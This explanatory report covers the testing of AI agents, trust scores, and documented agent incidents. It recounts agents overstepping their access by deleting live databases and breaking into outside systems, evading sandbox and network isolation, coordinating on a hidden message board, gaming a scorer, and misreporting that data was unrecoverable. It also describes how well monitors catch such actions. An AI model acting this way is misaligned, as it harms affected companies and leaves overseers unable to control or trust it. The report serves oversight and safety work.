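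In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures using only a model's replies. They break a rare failure into stages that are each common enough to measure. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those a very long one, and 10% of those an extremely long one, the chance of an extremely long reply is 1 in 1,000. The method can need as few as 200 prompts in total. But they generated the prompts artificially, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often a failure occurs in deployment. They studied only excessively long and repetitive replies.

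None of these three studies compared its forecasts with failures in a live product or tested an agent working with real tools. A daily cap on total refunds therefore protects the retailer from the worst outcomes better than a forecast that the agent will probably never empty the account.

### Trust scores and later incidents

A trust score is useful only if agents with high scores later cause less trouble than agents with low ones. No published study appears to compare agents' trust scores with their later incidents. AWS reports no such data for its scheme, so outsiders can't tell whether an agent that scores 90 is safer than one that scores 70.

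Developers still propose new scores. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten measures into a score from 0 to 100, and caps the total at 30 if an agent does very badly at security, reporting tool results faithfully, or carrying out actions correctly. Checking whether the cap and the ten weights are right requires comparing how agents with different scores perform in production.

One study, *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), did compare a score with something outside the test. A model rated the quality and trustworthiness of three comments from each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings had almost no correlation (0.03) with the upvotes the agents received. Upvotes may reward popularity rather than good conduct, and the study didn't count incidents, so this result doesn't show that the ratings were wrong.

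Counting incidents isn't enough to test a trust score fairly, because the score changes what an agent can do. Suppose a trusted agent issues 1,000 refunds without review and gets two wrong. A less trusted agent proposes 1,000 refunds and gets 20 wrong, but staff catch 19 of them. The trusted agent has caused twice as many incidents, even though it made a tenth as many errors and the score ranked the two correctly.

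A fair study would compare the agents' decisions on similar tasks, before anyone corrects them. The artificial cases that AWS plants in live traffic could make this comparison possible if agents at every tier received the same ones. The study would also need to be large. If high-scoring agents get 1 refund in 1,000 wrong and low-scoring agents get 3, detecting the difference reliably would take about 7,800 refunds from each group.

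A single retailer may never have that much data, but it can check its own forecasts as OpenAI did. Before promoting the refund agent, it could write down the failure rate it expects, such as three wrong refunds in the next 1,000, and have staff check all 1,000 afterwards. If they find 12, the tests understated the failure rate by a factor of about four, and the retailer should allow for that before the next promotion.

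## What agent incidents show about tests and access limits

No study has compared trust scores with later incidents, so individual cases are the next best evidence of how tests and access limits fail. In the best-documented cases, agents deleted two companies' live databases and broke into outside systems during security tests. The developers had often seen milder versions of the same behavior beforehand, and the agents usually had access they didn't need.

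### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, running as a coding agent in Cursor, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds, along with the backups stored in the same place.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credentials problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using a token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave full access to the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider.

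The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old, so Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data by April 27, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

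Anthropic had already reported in Opus 4.6's system card that the model showed more "overly agentic behavior" than the previous version when operating a computer, though not enough to affect its release. The model also sometimes took risky actions in coding work without asking, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In March 2026, Anthropic described an internal case in which an agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. The PocketOS agent did much the same a month later. PocketOS couldn't have learned from those reports how often its own agent would do this, but they were a good reason to check which credentials the agent could find.

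Crane says Railway's chief executive told him that the deletion shouldn't have been possible and that the company had tests for it, but it isn't clear which tests he meant. Railway continuously tests its own agent, which holds destructive changes for the user to review. Those tests wouldn't have covered the deletion request, which Cursor's agent sent directly to Railway's systems.

A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion. Crane says Railway offered no such token. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but the set-up process made it easy to create the broadest kind. The narrower tokens he describes limit where a program can act but not which actions it can take there, so a token for managing the live site's web addresses might still have been able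 to delete its database.

Delaying the deletion would have helped no matter which token the agent found. Railway's website already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Railway extended the delay to those requests within about a week and gave this incident as the reason (Railway, 2026).

Written rules against destructive commands didn't stop the agent. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If that is true, the agent was both overeager and mistaken about the environment, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

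### Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent then deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and over 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr explains that Replit used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. The team had told the agent to stop making changes, with eleven of the warnings in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce a freeze.

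The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He recovered it himself and later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's account. An organisation shouldn't rely on an agent to report how much damage it has done or whether staff can repair it.

Neither SaaStr nor Fortune mentions any earlier test of how the agent behaved during a freeze. Testers could easily have built one. SaaStr says the deletion followed database queries that returned no data, so a test could tell the agent to change nothing, give it an empty result and then check whether the database had changed. Public tests of this kind were still scarce in May 2026, when Qu and colleagues wrote that no existing benchmark measured overeager behaviour on harmless tasks.

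Separate databases would have protected the live data even if the agent had ignored every instruction. Replit introduced them after the incident, and its current documentation says that changes made during development don't directly alter live data. The company also announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, but this wasn't enough because the token let the agent act outside it.

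### Claude models in security tests

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model was told to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Anthropic examined the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

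| Model | What it did to real systems | What it wrote about its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
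| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Simulated, until it realised otherwise and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Simulated |

These conditions are far from ordinary business use. Anthropic had told the models to attack something, turned off the usual safeguards against hacking, and had not said which systems were off limits. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error prevented it.

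In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the first three incidents it found mainly to the test set-up, because the models had reasoned that their targets were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but largely carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. So its stated belief that nothing was real doesn't fully explain what it did.

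Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real but treated it as an authorized target. Anthropic replayed parts of the run, adding one piece of information each time.

| Information added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
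| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Statements about permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the target was real made almost none. This gives an ordinary business a reason to tell an agent explicitly which systems it may use. But Replit's agent ignored similar statements, so they can't replace an enforced limit.

Anthropic's earlier evaluations had found milder forms of the biased reasoning and the recklessness, but had given no indication of anything this severe. The company had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated.

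One earlier test result did point in the right direction. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version without this training scored slightly worse on alignment tests. But the gap was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the training a mistake.

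After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the security exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. A test could therefore have revealed this behaviour if someone had thought of the scenario. The rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the model running the test tries to provoke misbehaviour. The tested models were also right when they concluded that the environment was simulated.

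The underlying behaviour also appeared outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave models software tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, while Mythos 5.1 never did.

Anthropic believes that properly cutting off the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but that works only when the task doesn't need the internet. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

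Anthropic applied auto mode, an automated reviewer, to the records of three incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. A second monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't see the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. This result supports hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer, as auto mode does. However, the second monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing.

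### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident began in a similar test but involved far more agents. In July 2026, the company was measuring how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

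METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

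Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents had found a way to cheat, but they believed the scoring program would check how they got their answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check how answers were obtained.

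Unlike Mythos 5, some of these agents recognised that they were attacking a real company without permission and continued anyway. Others refused to take part. One agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A refund agent would make the same mistake if it treated a scheduling agent's note as authorisation.

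OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks, through monitoring rather than a test score. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the board, but they decided not to stop the test. On July 4, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day. The managers responsible for incident response hadn't understood why the message board mattered.

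Stopping the test in June would not by itself have prevented the attack, which came from tests that started on July 7 or later. But if the managers had understood the message board, they might have kept testing paused for longer. OpenAI says some of the early signs should have triggered an earlier response. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI's usual safeguards were also missing. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and harness cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is further evidence that results from one harness may not apply to another.

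### Near misses inside Anthropic

Anthropic describes three dangerous actions from its internal records that the reviewer in auto mode blocked. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an agent tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, an agent chose full administrative control when a user had asked for read-only access to billing data.

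These agents went beyond what users had authorised, as did the agents that deleted remote code branches and uploaded an engineer's access token in Anthropic's earlier incidents. The later agents did no damage because something checked their actions first. But each agent could attempt far more than its task required. An account without permission to create administrators would have stopped the third action even if the reviewer had missed it.

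Anthropic published the three examples while explaining why auto mode would become the default, and it did not list any harmful actions that auto mode had allowed. The examples show that the reviewer can prevent serious harm, but not how reliably it does so.

An organisation could base its records of such cases on Lim and Neo's grading method, which gives one score for how far an action went beyond what the user authorised and another for how serious the unauthorised action was. If the retailer's payment system rejects an unauthorised $5,000 refund, the agent's conduct is as bad as if the payment had gone through, but a log of losses alone would omit the attempt because no money was lost.

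### Conduct, permissions and wrong beliefs

Most of these cases had more than one cause.

| Case | Conduct that a test could look for | Excess access | Wrong belief about the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Using a credential it found; deleting data unasked | A token for the whole hosting account | Possibly that only staging would be affected |
| Replit | Ignoring an order to change nothing | The live database during development | That nobody could restore the data |
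| Claude security tests | Dismissing evidence; continuing recklessly | The open internet | That targets were simulated or part of the exercise |
| Hugging Face | Knowingly going beyond the task | A shared service that became a route to the internet | That the scoring program checked their methods |
| Anthropic near misses | Going beyond the request | Power to publish, delete or grant access widely | Not clear |

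Every row involves excess access, partly because an agent that oversteps without enough access to cause harm rarely makes the news. This selection helps make restricting access look like the most dependable remedy. Still, the restrictions that would have helped, such as a narrower token or a separate database, didn't require anyone to predict the agent's behaviour.

Tests could have found much of this conduct, but only with the right scenarios. Testers would readily think to check whether an agent uses a stray credential, but they are much less likely to think of a security exercise with no permitted solution and an accidentally open internet connection.

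An agent's wrong beliefs are harder to test for because people often share them. Crane didn't know what his company's token could do, SaaStr didn't know that its development and live databases were the same, and Anthropic and its testing partner thought internet access was off. Testers who share such a belief will probably build it into the test, so it is better to check the environment itself. Before connecting its refund agent, the retailer could log in with the agent's credentials and try to delete a test record or open an outside website.

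### Why incident lists can't give failure rates

To calculate a failure rate, an organisation needs to know both how often the failure happened and how often it could have happened. Nobody publishes the number of coding sessions in which an agent could have deleted a live database, so the PocketOS and Replit cases can't show whether this happens once in a thousand such sessions or once in a hundred million.

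Even an exact count of runs may not help. Anthropic's July review found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After finding a seventh run in August, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, a rate of about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mostly because the larger search included far more transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible. Neither rate applies to a retailer whose agent has a different task and different access.

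Incident lists are also selective. The database deletions became widely known because the founders wrote about them. Anthropic's first set of incidents affected three organisations. It had reached two of them by late July, and neither had noticed the intrusions. A company may also prefer to keep an embarrassing failure private. METR says it knew during its investigation that its report might discourage AI developers from inviting outside researchers in future. It says this influenced its editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

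The entries can be wrong, so measuring severity from them can overstate the lasting harm. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports significant data loss, which was true only until Railway restored the database.

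Hindsight makes failures look easier to prevent than they were. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. The June 27 alert also looks like a clear warning now, but to judge whether staff should have acted on it, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

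According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. This would reduce selective reporting, but a company would still have to record ordinary use to calculate how often incidents occur. The retailer can do this for its own agent by logging every refund attempt, including those that staff or the payment system blocked.
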